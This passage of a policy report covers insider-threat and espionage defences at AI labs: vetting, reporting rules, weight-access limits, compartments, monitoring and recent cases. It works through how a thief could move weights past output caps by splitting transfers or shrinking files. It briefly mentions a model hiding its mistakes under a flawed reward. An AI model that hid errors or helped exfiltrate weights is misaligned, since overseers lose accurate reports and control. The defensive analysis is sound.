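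The state's labour code also lets employees seek lost wages if an employer demotes, suspends or dismisses them for lawful conduct outside working hours and away from its premises. Courts have read this provision narrowly, as a way of enforcing rights employees already have, so it doesn't ban every rule about what they do outside work. A lab can still act on a conflict of interest, such as an undeclared job with a competitor. Punishing someone merely for visiting relatives or dating a foreign national would be much riskier legally.

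California protects employees' political activities and limits when employers can ask for their personal social media, with an exception for some investigations. A reporting form should therefore let staff describe a LinkedIn message in their own words instead of asking for access to their accounts. State privacy law also requires large companies to tell employees what personal information they collect and how long they will keep it. A lab should have an employment lawyer check what triggers a report and the penalties for not filing one, especially if it plans to use the same rule in other states or countries.

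### Whether reports catch only the honest

One objection to the system is that a spy won't report himself. Ding hid his start-up from Google, and another form probably wouldn't have made him disclose it. The trigger rule would also miss a volunteer who contacts an embassy on his own.

Honest employees can expose a recruiter who is also trying to recruit a dishonest one. Suppose a false consultancy approaches ten people at a lab, and each has a 30% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, and the chance that at least two do is about 85%. Even if each person has only a 5% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is about 40%. Once someone reports the approach, the security team can warn everyone and ask whether others have had the same offer.

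This only works if the recruiter approaches several people and leaves something that connects the approaches, such as a name, an email address or a set of questions. A careful service could use a different identity for each target or concentrate on one person. Employees on the same team may also stay silent for the same reason, such as a manager who mocks security, which would make the true chance lower than calculated.

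The reporting duty also helps the lab after someone has lied. If access logs later point to an employee with an undeclared paid contact, the lab can ask why he hid it and restrict his access while it investigates. He may have kept quiet out of embarrassment or fear, so the lab should not treat the missing report as proof of spying.

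## Screening applicants and re-checking staff

Employers screen applicants to keep out people whom a foreign state has prepared or who are lying about their names. Reporting rules are little use against such people, because the rules depend on staff who want to protect the lab. Employers also re-check staff, because someone who was honest when they joined may change.

Before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that job seekers using false identities had targeted it and that it expected more of them (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). A state did not necessarily send them, since ordinary fraudsters also want well-paid jobs.

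### North Korea's remote workers

The best-documented false applicants are North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at US companies to earn money for their government. A broker supplies the identity of a real American, and the worker applies under that name. The company that hires him ships a laptop to a US address, where an accomplice keeps it running, often alongside many others in what investigators call a laptop farm. The worker controls the laptop from abroad, so he appears to be working from an American home. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) notes that some workers also use AI-generated images.

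On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced two arrests and charges against 14 people. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that agents had searched more than 40 homes in Texas that September and seized 187 laptops and other devices. Prosecutors say the two arrested Americans helped North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies in 17 states.

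Earlier cases were larger. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that Christina Chapman received 102 months in prison. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* reports that Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang's scheme used the stolen identities of at least 80 people.

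| Case | US companies | Proceeds | Average per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman, sentenced July 2025 | More than 300 | More than $17 million | About $57,000 |
| Wang and Wang, sentenced April 2026 | More than 100 | More than $5 million | About $50,000 |
| Two Americans charged in October 2026 | About 70 | More than $3 million | About $43,000 |

Some companies may appear in more than one case, so adding up the figures could count them twice. The figures also leave out undiscovered schemes. The averages are well below a year's pay for most US software engineers, which suggests that many of these workers don't keep a job for long and that wages are their main aim. A worker who came for the wages can still copy whatever his job gives him access to, or sell that access.

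An ordinary background check may not catch an applicant using a stolen identity, because the name belongs to a real person with a clean record. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme* describes a broker whose stolen identities got North Koreans jobs at 40 companies. The employer has to establish that the applicant is the person in the records, and the easiest way is to meet him. A lab could ask every new employee to show identity documents and collect their work laptop in person. Someone who sat in on the interviews should be present, in case a different person turns up.

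For staff who stay remote, a lab could look for several laptops shipped to one address, remote-control software on a new machine, or an employee who never appears on camera. Some honest people will match one of these signs. A state could also send an impostor in person, but he would risk arrest, and the scheme would no longer be cheap enough to be worth running at hundreds of companies.

### Applicants who are who they say they are

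A long-term agent is much harder to screen out. He has a real degree, real publications and former colleagues who will praise his work. He only has to conceal his arrangement with a foreign intelligence service, which he may have made years before applying. Meeting him in person would reveal nothing unusual.

Such agents are probably rarer than employees who turn later. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) says that most known insiders became active after joining and that deliberate infiltration is less common. Good infiltrators are less likely to be discovered, so their true share could be higher. Martin and Mercer also write that many established personnel security practices have little evidence behind them.

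Two cases at AI companies fit the pattern of staff who get into trouble after joining. Linwei Ding had worked at Google for about three years before his first upload. In October 2026, US agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A member of the Saudi royal family had been in regular contact with him and had tried to hire him for an AI startup in Saudi Arabia, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). No court has decided whether he is guilty, and the reported facts don't show that anyone sent him to OpenAI. Neither man used a false name, so both would have passed an identity check.

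### How the US government decides whom to trust

US security clearances require a much deeper check than private employers normally make. *The Personnel Vetting Process* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues) describes up to six steps, starting with a job offer that depends on the result. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, and the agency runs quick checks of identity, citizenship, credit and law-enforcement records. Some agencies then grant temporary access. An investigator compares the applicant's answers with records and may interview the applicant, references and other contacts. An adjudicator reads the file and decides, and anyone who passes goes into continuous vetting.

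Adjudicators apply Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which has thirteen criteria:

- Loyalties: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, and foreign preference (acting as though one favours another country).
- Conduct: personal conduct, which includes honesty during the check itself, sexual behaviour and criminal conduct.
- Pressures and health: finances, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions.
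- Work: handling of protected information, outside activities and use of computer systems.

Under the foreign-influence criterion, adjudicators assess whether a foreign contact or financial interest creates a heightened risk that someone could pressure, manipulate or persuade the applicant. A relative abroad doesn't automatically disqualify an applicant. Adjudicators consider which country is involved, whether it targets US secrets, and what the relative does there. Rare and casual contact counts in the applicant's favour, as do prompt reporting and strong ties to the United States. An applicant whose sister works for a Chinese security bureau would face far more questions than one whose retired parents live in Canada.

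Adjudicators weigh the whole of a person's life and resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security. They can therefore refuse an applicant without finding them disloyal.

Some of these criteria suit an AI lab poorly. A French researcher may legitimately prefer France, and a lab has no good reason to judge anyone's sexual behaviour. Foreign influence, debt, undeclared outside work and past handling of secrets are more relevant. A lab could also stop granting temporary access and instead start new employees on ordinary work, giving them access to the most sensitive systems only after the check is complete.

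### Checking again after someone joins

Clearance holders used to face a new investigation only every five to ten years. Continuous vetting replaces those investigations with automated checks of seven types of information: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records and matters specific to an agency. Walsh and her co-authors write that all federal employees, contractors and members of the armed services are now enrolled. Enrollees still have to update their questionnaires every five years.

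Security reports at the Defense Department miss most arrests, and an automated search of records can find an arrest that nobody reported. But widespread enrolment doesn't show that these searches catch spies. They find events that leave records, usually American ones. They might have detected Ding's trips to China, but probably not his start-up in Shanghai or a friendship with a recruiter.

In *Closing Insider Threat Gaps*, MacGlashing, whose company sells security software, promotes continuous vetting with the case of Joseph Schmidt, a former Army intelligence sergeant who passed his initial screening and pleaded guilty in 2025 to trying to give military secrets to China. But Schmidt contacted Chinese representatives only after he had left the Army, and MacGlashing concedes that tracking current employees would not have covered him. A lab likewise can't keep vetting people who have left,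 so it has to make sure they take no files or working credentials with them.

The Pentagon expected to complete the computer system behind continuous vetting in 2019, but it paused development in 2024 and now aims for a full transition by the end of the 2028 fiscal year. The government had more than 725,000 investigations pending in June 2018, which shows how far vetting can fall behind demand. Officials hope AI will help. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes one who described using it for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. Faster checks would shorten the wait for applicants but wouldn't make a hidden relationship easier to find.

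### Why screening everyone flags so many innocent people

Spies are rare, so even a fairly accurate test flags far more innocent people than spies. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, imagined giving a polygraph test to 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A polygraph measures breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. The council assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that if one spy and one innocent person took the test, the spy would get the more suspicious result 90% of the time.

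The examiner still has to decide how suspicious a result must be before someone fails. The council compared two settings:

| | Set to catch most spies | Set to flag few people |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 1 in 201 | About 1 in 21 |

The first setting puts 16% of the innocent staff under suspicion, and the second misses most of the spies. The example may also overstate the polygraph's accuracy, because the council thought the test was almost certainly less accurate in screening than in tests about a specific incident. A trained agent may also learn to beat it. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraphs while spying for Moscow. The council concluded that the test was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening their employees.

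Suppose an employer tests only the 100 people with the most sensitive access, using the setting that catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 16% of everyone else.

| People tested | Spies among them | Spies who fail, on average | Innocent people who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 10 | 8 | 1,598 | 1 in 201 |
| 100, with spies as common as elsewhere | 0.1 | 0.08 | 16 | 1 in 201 |
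| 100, with one spy among them | 1 | 0.8 | 16 | 1 in 21 |

Testing a smaller group makes a failed test more likely to indicate a spy only if spies are more common in that group. This is plausible if the group has access to the weights, because a foreign service would rather have an agent with that access than one without it, but nobody knows how much more common spies would be.

Testing the smaller group does make follow-up practical. If each failed test leads to 40 hours of investigation, testing everyone would require about 64,000 hours and testing 100 people about 640. Suppose that the investigation also correctly flags 80% of the spies who reach it and wrongly flags 16% of the innocent people, independently of the first test. In the group with one spy, about 2.5 innocent people would remain under suspicion, and the chance that any remaining suspect was the spy would rise to about one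 in five, which is still far too low to justify dismissing anyone.

The same arithmetic applies to background checks, although nobody has comparable accuracy figures for them. It favours screening by access, with a light check for most staff and a deep one for the few who can reach the most sensitive material. The drawback is that spies outside this small group don't get the deep check. In the version of the example where spies are equally common everywhere, 9.9 of the ten would be among the 9,900 untested people. Screening by access therefore works only if the lab keeps those people away from its most valuable secrets.

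Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes vetting foreign staff in tiers based on their access, and the SL5 standard for AI security has similar tiers. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watchlists. Those who query unreleased models or test models for dangerous weapons or hacking skills would also answer questions about travel, continuing contacts and financial ties in countries of concern. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting. A US citizen with access to the weights could do as much damage as a foreign employee, so a lab should apply the deeper checks to everyone in a sensitive role.

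### What a private employer can check

Gekker and colleagues write that standard commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment, so they miss contact with a foreign intelligence service and debts that could expose someone to blackmail. Even a basic check is useful if the employer does it properly. Opexus, a US government contractor, hired twin brothers as engineers in 2023 and 2024 although both had a decade-old federal conviction for wire fraud and hacking the State Department. According to MacGlashing, their past came out only when one brother applied for another job in 2025. Minutes into the meeting where Opexus fired them, one brother deleted dozens of federal databases using access the company had not yet revoked.

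A lab in California could make these checks:

| Check | What it might reveal | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Identity documents, in person | A stolen or borrowed identity | Useless against someone using his own name |
| Degrees, past jobs, publications and references | An invented career | A long-term agent may have a real one |
| Criminal records | Convictions like those of the Opexus brothers | Generally only after a conditional job offer |
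| Company registers and sanctions lists | An undeclared start-up or directorship | Common names produce false matches, and a friend can hold the shares |
| Credit report | Heavy debt | Only for certain jobs, including some with access to trade secrets |
| Questions about foreign funding and outside work | A conflict of interest | The lab depends on the applicant's honesty |

The last check is much weaker than its government equivalent, because lying on a clearance form is a crime, while someone who lies to a lab usually risks only their job. Discrimination law restricts how a lab may treat applicants from different countries, so the lab should ask everyone in the same role the same questions.

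The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using polygraphs to screen applicants. They can ask current staff to take one only in narrow circumstances, such as the investigation of a specific theft. Given the council's figures, labs lose little from these limits. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article about labs recruiting insider-threat investigators, reports that security officers have suggested checks of applicants' finances and social media, and even polygraphs.

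### California's screening law

Labs often pay an outside firm to investigate applicants. In California, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies if the firm reports on an applicant's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. The employer must first tell the applicant in writing what the investigation will cover and get written permission. The applicant can ask for a copy of the report. If the employer breaks these rules, the applicant can sue for losses or $10,000, whichever is greater.

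Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a US Senate committee that the law can prevent companies from checking applicants for foreign influence. He argued that a company shouldn't have to show applicants its counterintelligence assessments of them.

Lyons has a stronger point about the report than about the notice. Any agent applying to a frontier lab will expect a background check, so telling him about it reveals little. A copy of the report could help a foreign service prepare its next applicant better, because it might show which part of a cover story failed or which front company investigators had recognised.

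But secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose an investigator finds that a different Wei Zhang from the applicant co-authored papers with a Chinese military university. If the applicant saw the report, he could correct the mistake in an afternoon by sending his publication list. Otherwise, he would lose the job without learning why, and other labs using the same firm might reject him too. Names that differ in Chinese characters often become identical in English, so this error would fall mostly on people who already attract more suspicion. If a check wrongly flagged 16% of innocent applicants, as the polygraph does in the council's example, secrecy would hide many such errors.

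The law is also less of an obstacle to re-checking staff than to screening applicants. An employer doesn't have to follow its rules on notice, permission and copies when it orders a report on someone it suspects of wrongdoing. A lab that found an engineer copying restricted files could have him investigated without warning him. It couldn't use the exception for routine checks, since a foreign birthplace or a cousin in Beijing is not evidence of wrongdoing.

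Just Security suggests that Congress could override the procedural rules for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. A narrower change would still require investigators to disclose the facts that counted against an applicant, but let them withhold how they learned those facts. An applicant who had been confused with someone of the same name could then point out the mistake, though a foreign service might still learn something from the facts alone. An independent reviewer could handle cases where even the facts would expose a source.

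### Help from the federal government

The government could fill some of the gaps, because it knows things about foreign intelligence services that no lab can find out. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. The 120-day deadline for doing so was 3 October. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, as well as other support such as threat intelligence and joint security tests.

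Under this wording, officials could meet the deadline by sharing threat intelligence, without vetting anyone. The memorandum also gives companies no right to demand help, and any programme depends on existing law and available money.

As of early December 2026, neither the government nor the labs appear to have announced a vetting programme under the memorandum. One could exist without public notice. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of a new government process for advanced AI remained confidential. But labs shouldn't plan their hiring around a programme that nobody has publicly confirmed.

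Gekker and colleagues describe two ways the government could help. It could extend full security clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or it could carry out selected checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. The more than 20 leaders and experts behind their study ranked enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness but did not rank them in the top ten for importance.

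Selected checks look more practical than full clearances. Normally only US citizens can hold clearances, so requiring them would exclude many of the people labs most want to hire. Clearance investigations also cover matters a lab doesn't need to know about, and they would add to the caseload of a system that has struggled with the cases it has. If a lab requested selected checks on 100 people instead of 3,000, the government would have 97% fewer people to examine.

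Just Security describes an arrangement in which the government would keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation about access. This would reduce the conflict with California's law, but it would make the Wei Zhang problem worse, because even the lab couldn't look for the mistake. Few labs would overrule a federal warning, so the recommendation would in practice be a veto. Officials could also misuse it against a researcher who had criticised the government.

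A fair programme would need an appeals process. People refused a clearance may be able to challenge the decision, and anyone the government advises a lab not to trust should have at least the same chance. The lab should also be free to give them other work while they appeal.

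## Limiting and monitoring what staff can reach

Some spies will pass every check, and some honest employees will start spying later. A lab can still limit how much any one person can take and watch for signs of theft. Weights and research knowledge leak in different ways, so they need different limits.

### Limits on the weights

Most people who work with a model never need a copy of its weights. They send it questions, measure its answers or run experiments on it, and a lab can let them do all this through tools that run where the weights are kept and return only the results. Only the few engineers who move or repair the weight files then need to read them directly.

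Even those engineers shouldn't be able to act alone. Under two-person approval, one engineer asks for access and gives a reason, and a colleague has to agree before the system releases anything. If a lab has 98% confidence in each employee, an illustrative figure from Nevo, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 50 people would leak the weights, but only a 26% chance that at least two would. With ten people, the figures are 18% and 1.6%. Two-person approval therefore works far better when fewer people have access.

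The calculation overstates the danger by assuming that any two dishonest people could find each other and cooperate. But it also assumes that honest people never approve a bad request, and this understates the danger, because someone who gets 30 requests a day will soon stop reading them. A lab could pick approvers at random from another team, show them exactly which files would go where, and occasionally send a fake request to see whether anyone objects.

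How much time a cap on outgoing data gives the security team depends on how tight it is. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so dividing 8 trillion by the permitted number of bits per second gives the time it takes to leave:

| Cap on outgoing data | Time for one terabyte to leave |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
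| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years |

A model's answers are small enough to fit under a tight cap on outgoing data. A server that produces 1,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends only 32 kilobits a second. But a large lab runs its models on many servers, and 1,000 servers capped at 100 kilobits a second each can together send 100 megabits a second. A thief who controlled them all could take a different piece of the file from each and finish in 22 hours. The lab therefore also needs to monitor the total sent by all its servers.

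A thief can also shrink the file by storing each number in four bits instead of sixteen. This makes the model slightly worse but the file four times smaller, which would cut the transfer from 93 days to 23. A network cap doesn't stop anyone from carrying storage out of the building. A terabyte fits on a memory card smaller than a fingernail, so a ban on local copies has to cover the servers' ports and discarded drives as well as laptops.

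These limits cause the most trouble for safety researchers who study what happens inside a model. A hypothetical model with 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, generates 2 megabytes of internal data for every token it reads. Recording a million tokens produces 2 terabytes, as much as the weights of a large model. Researchers can't download that much under a tight cap, so the cap will limit alignment research unless the lab gives them enough computing power and storage to analyse the data where it is.

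### Dividing up knowledge

A compartment is a body of information open only to named people who need it for their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartments the central organising principle for protecting insights, and make them stricter at each level from SL2 to SL5. The aim is to reduce the number of devices that hold an insight and the number of people who know all of it.

The weakest kind of compartment is an informal agreement within a team, for example not to discuss its training method at lunch. A lab can go further and keep a list of members, with a separate chat channel, document folder and code repository that only they can open. The list needs an owner who removes people when they change projects, or it will only grow.

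Encrypting each compartment's files with a different key, released only to that compartment's members, is stronger still. An administrator who can copy every disk in the company then gets only unreadable files, provided they don't also control the keys, and someone who steals one key can open only one compartment. At the two highest levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add isolated rooms, shielded to keep outsiders from picking up signals from the equipment.

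Internal search tools and AI assistants can bypass these limits. An assistant that can read every document in the company may reveal a document's contents to someone who isn't allowed to open it. The lab should restrict these tools, and any AI agents that employees run, to the permissions of the person using them.

Dividing information into compartments can't much restrict what people know when their jobs span several teams. An engineer who combines several teams' methods into one training run has to know most of those methods, and senior managers know nearly everything. An intelligence service that recruits one of these people can learn what most or all of the compartments contain.

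### Los Alamos

The US wartime atomic bomb project tried both restricting information and sharing it among staff. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted each worker to know only what their own job required. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico where scientists designed the bomb, resisted this. His scientists could attend a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's problems and talk to colleagues in other divisions.

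This openness probably sped up the work, though nobody can say by how much. In 1944 the laboratory's staff discovered that plutonium from reactors would start its chain reaction too early in the gun-type bomb they had planned. That summer, Oppenheimer reorganised much of the laboratory around implosion, a harder design that squeezes the plutonium with explosives. He could move people quickly because many of them already understood the problem.

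The openness at Los Alamos didn't keep out spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, joined the theoretical division in August 1944. In June 1945, about six weeks before the first test, he gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, independently passed secrets to the Soviets, so their scientists could check one account against the other.

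Strict compartments would have protected less than this suggests. Fuchs worked on implosion, so he would have been inside the most important compartment, though he might have learned less about the rest of the weapon. David Greenglass, a machinist who also spied at Los Alamos, had a much narrower view, and the sketches he handed over were far cruder. Compartments would therefore have limited how many subjects a spy could report on, but not how well he could describe his own work.

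Los Alamos could also let its scientists talk openly with each other because it restricted their contact with the outside. Guards controlled the gates, censors read the mail, and scientists couldn't publish their work or travel freely. An AI lab's researchers live in a city full of competitors, and many publish papers, so a lab that copied the weekly colloquium without these restrictions would be taking a greater risk than Oppenheimer did.

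OpenAI has moved towards Groves' approach. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had introduced "information tenting", under which staff on a sensitive project could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues admitted to it. The company also reportedly kept some technology on computers without an internet connection and put fingerprint locks on some rooms. There are no public figures on whether these measures prevented leaks or slowed research.

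### What safety staff lose

Secrecy during the atomic bomb project also created a safety problem. Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos, recalled that workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were storing material in dangerous ways because nobody had told them what it was for. Uranium in water can start a chain reaction in smaller amounts than dry uranium. The workers could follow safety rules properly only after Los Alamos insisted on explaining why the rules were needed.

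Dividing an AI lab into compartments could keep staff from learning about safety problems that affect their work. Suppose one team writes a test of whether models lie, and a team in another compartment trains a new model on a large set of internal documents that happens to include the test. The model scores very well. Safety staff who can't see the training data will conclude that the model is honest, and the people who can see the data don't know that the test exists. A team that finds a flaw in the way it rewards a model may also have no way to warn another team that has copied the method.

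A lab could reduce this loss by keeping training recipes secret but sharing the problems teams find. For example, a notice that a certain kind of reward led a model to hide mistakes can warn every team without describing the rest of the training method. The lab could also let a few named safety reviewers read across all compartments and question any team. These reviewers would be obvious targets for a foreign intelligence service, so they should be vetted as deeply as staff with access to the weights. But without them, nobody outside management could check the whole system, and managers have an interest in releasing the product.

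### How an insider-threat team works

An insider-threat team first works out what is normal. An engineer might usually open about 40 documents a day, nearly all from her own project, and rarely work after eight in the evening. Comparing her with colleagues in the same job helps avoid flagging an entire team whenever a deadline approaches.

Suppose software then alerts the team that she has opened 600 documents from another project over two evenings. An analyst looks for an ordinary explanation and finds that she changes teams on Monday. He closes the alert without contacting her or her manager. Most reviews should end like this, and the analyst should record the reason so that the same pattern doesn't trigger another alert.

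If there is no such explanation and she has also sent files to a personal account, the analyst takes the case to a lawyer before looking further. The lawyer checks whether the evidence justifies reading her messages, which privacy and employment laws apply, and whether she may be collecting evidence for a regulator, since whistleblower law may protect that. The lawyer should have the power to stop the search.

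The team should search her history first, as the Ding case showed. Depending on the evidence, it might then ask her about the files, suspend her access while it preserves the logs, or call the FBI. A person should make any decision to suspend or accuse someone, but software may act on its own to interrupt a large transfer that is already under way.

### How well monitoring detects theft

Between August and December 2005, Gary Min, a chemist at DuPont, opened about 22,000 abstracts and 16,700 full documents in the company's electronic library, 15 times as many as the next heaviest user. Simple monitoring that compared his use with his colleagues' would have singled him out, but DuPont discovered how much he had opened only after he resigned.

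Slow theft is harder to spot. Ding uploaded 1,255 documents at an average of only about five per working day. An alarm set to catch sudden bursts would not go off at that rate. A running total of what each person has moved outside the network over a year would be more useful.

The accuracy of the detection software is hard to judge because companies rarely publish data about their own insiders. Many researchers test their methods on artificial records from CERT, a division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that studies insider threats. One version of the data has 1,000 invented employees, 70 of them malicious, and another has 4,000 with only five. If a program caught 90% of malicious employees and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, more than half of the people it flagged in the first version would be malicious, compared with about 2% in the second. Good results on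 data with a high share of malicious employees are therefore weak evidence of how well a program would work at a real lab.

Alerts also take time to investigate. If the software flags each person in a 3,000-person lab on one working day in 100, the team will get 30 alerts a day, which is ten hours of work at 20 minutes each. Raising the threshold so that the software flags each person on one day in 1,000 would cut this to one hour, but the team would miss more thefts. A lab could use the lower threshold for the few people who can reach weights or several compartments, and the higher one for everyone else. Fifty people on the lower threshold would produce one alert every two days.

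### Whether better management would work instead

Staff who know they are monitored may trust their employer less, and grievance is one of the reasons people spy. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore and colleagues, 2016), CERT researchers examined three things that might make staff less likely to harm an employer: interest in the work, good relations with colleagues, and a belief that the organisation values them and treats them fairly. This last belief, which psychologists call perceived organisational support, had the clearest link with less insider misbehaviour.

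The study was exploratory and relied partly on a small survey of organisations with insider-threat programmes. Causation could also run the other way, because managers who have dealt with several thefts may become less generous to everyone. The researchers didn't assign some companies to supportive management and others to surveillance, so their work can't show that one reduces risk more than the other. They recommended a balance of the two.

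Supportive management seems most likely to help with employees who would otherwise become angry enough to steal. It would do little to stop an agent placed in the lab by a state, or someone whose relatives are under threat. It is still worth having for other reasons, and it doesn't produce false alarms. A lab could promise to answer complaints about pay, credit or safety by a fixed date. It could also tell staff which activities it logs and who can see the records, since vague rumours of surveillance may do more damage than the surveillance itself.

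### The recording device at OpenAI

Much of the monitoring described so far covers computers, but the case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer whom US agents arrested in October 2026, concerns a microphone. The following timeline draws on the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the longer account of the complaint in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), and later reports from the court.

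| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Alfozan joins OpenAI as an engineer | Complaint |
| 17 August to 16 September 2026 | He asks a workplace productivity tool about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives and outside partners meet | Allegation |
| 24 to 30 September | Someone uses a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build, hide and remotely reach a recorder | Allegation |
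| About 28 September | Someone installs the device in an executive conference room | OpenAI's conclusion |
| About 30 September | OpenAI staff find it | Complaint |
| 5 October | Alfozan enters the room and appears to look behind the television | Allegation, with video footage |
| 9 October | OpenAI dismisses him and agents arrest him | Reported fact |
| 19 October | A judge orders him held as a flight risk | Court decision |
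| 6 November | He pleads not guilty | Court record |
| 24 November | The same judge orders his release on bond | Court decision |
| 25 November | Prosecutors ask the court to put him back in custody | Court record |

The device was in a USB port on the back of a television, wrapped in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. Neither account explains why staff looked there. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* that OpenAI asked its own AI models to identify the device.

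Several pieces of evidence allegedly connect the hidden device to Alfozan. Cameras recorded him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there. On 5 October, according to the complaint, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found a similar device beside his wallet and identity card. The chatbot account is potentially the closest link, because someone used it on 27 and 28 September to ask about the hidden device's MAC address, a number that identifies a piece of network hardware. Prosecutors say the account shared several identifying details with Alfozan's own, but they would still have to convince a jury that he typed the questions.

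Some later reports say the device was planted on 5 October. That can't be right if OpenAI found it around 30 September, and the footage from 5 October appears to show him returning to the room.

Alfozan faces one charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. He pleaded not guilty, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal's coverage. Reports up to 3 December mention no charge of espionage, trade-secret theft or acting as an unregistered foreign agent. OpenAI said in October that it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

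Prosecutors have nevertheless stressed his links with Saudi Arabia. They say the Saudi government paid for one-way tickets home for his wife and son, which a member of the Saudi military later rebooked. His lawyer replied that the man was a relative by marriage and that the wife had left because of a visa problem. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles also offered to cover his whole bond, which Judge Alex Tse compared to a blank cheque.

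By late November Tse had changed his mind about detention. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, he told prosecutors that "there is no spy story that we're talking about right now". Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that the defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that their investigation wasn't finished. Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in northern California. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that his share of the $1 million bond is $500,000 and that three friends are guaranteeing the rest.

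The request to jail him again contains more serious allegations. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that investigators say they found dozens of recordings, many of which may contain trade secrets, along with AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. At least one recorded meeting allegedly involved representatives of a foreign government. Prosecutors also say he exchanged messages with officials at a Saudi ministry, in addition to his contact with the royal family. None of this shows that anyone in Saudi Arabia asked for the recordings or received them.

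KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that the court would hear the request on 3 December. The trial is due to start in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

If the allegation about dozens of recordings is true, a device that spent only about two days behind a television is unlikely to have made them all, so OpenAI probably missed earlier recording. Network caps and encryption keys don't protect secrets that people read aloud, so a compartment has to include the rooms where its members talk. The lab could admit only people on the compartment's list, log every entry, search the rooms at irregular intervals and block unused ports on the equipment. It could also hide executives' calendars from staff who don't arrange their meetings. An analyst reviewing someone's repeated visits to a restricted room would want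 to see whether that person had asked where meeting rooms were, but an alert for every such question would be useless because new employees ask all the time.

### When people leave

Departing employees have a reason to take something with them, and CERT's studies of intellectual-property theft found that many thieves did so in the month before they left. Lawsuits between technology companies describe similar behaviour, though a complaint gives only the plaintiff's side. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that Xuechen Li, one of xAI's first engineers, sold about $7 million of company shares and resigned three days later to join OpenAI. xAI alleges that he admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had taken secrets and tried to hide the theft.

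A month later xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired at least eight xAI employees to obtain confidential information, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025). In July 2026 Apple alleged that an engineer who had left for OpenAI's hardware division never returned a company laptop, kept access to file servers and had a friend at Apple who continued to share internal information (Fortune, 2026). None of these suits is about a foreign state, but an intelligence service could exploit the same gaps.

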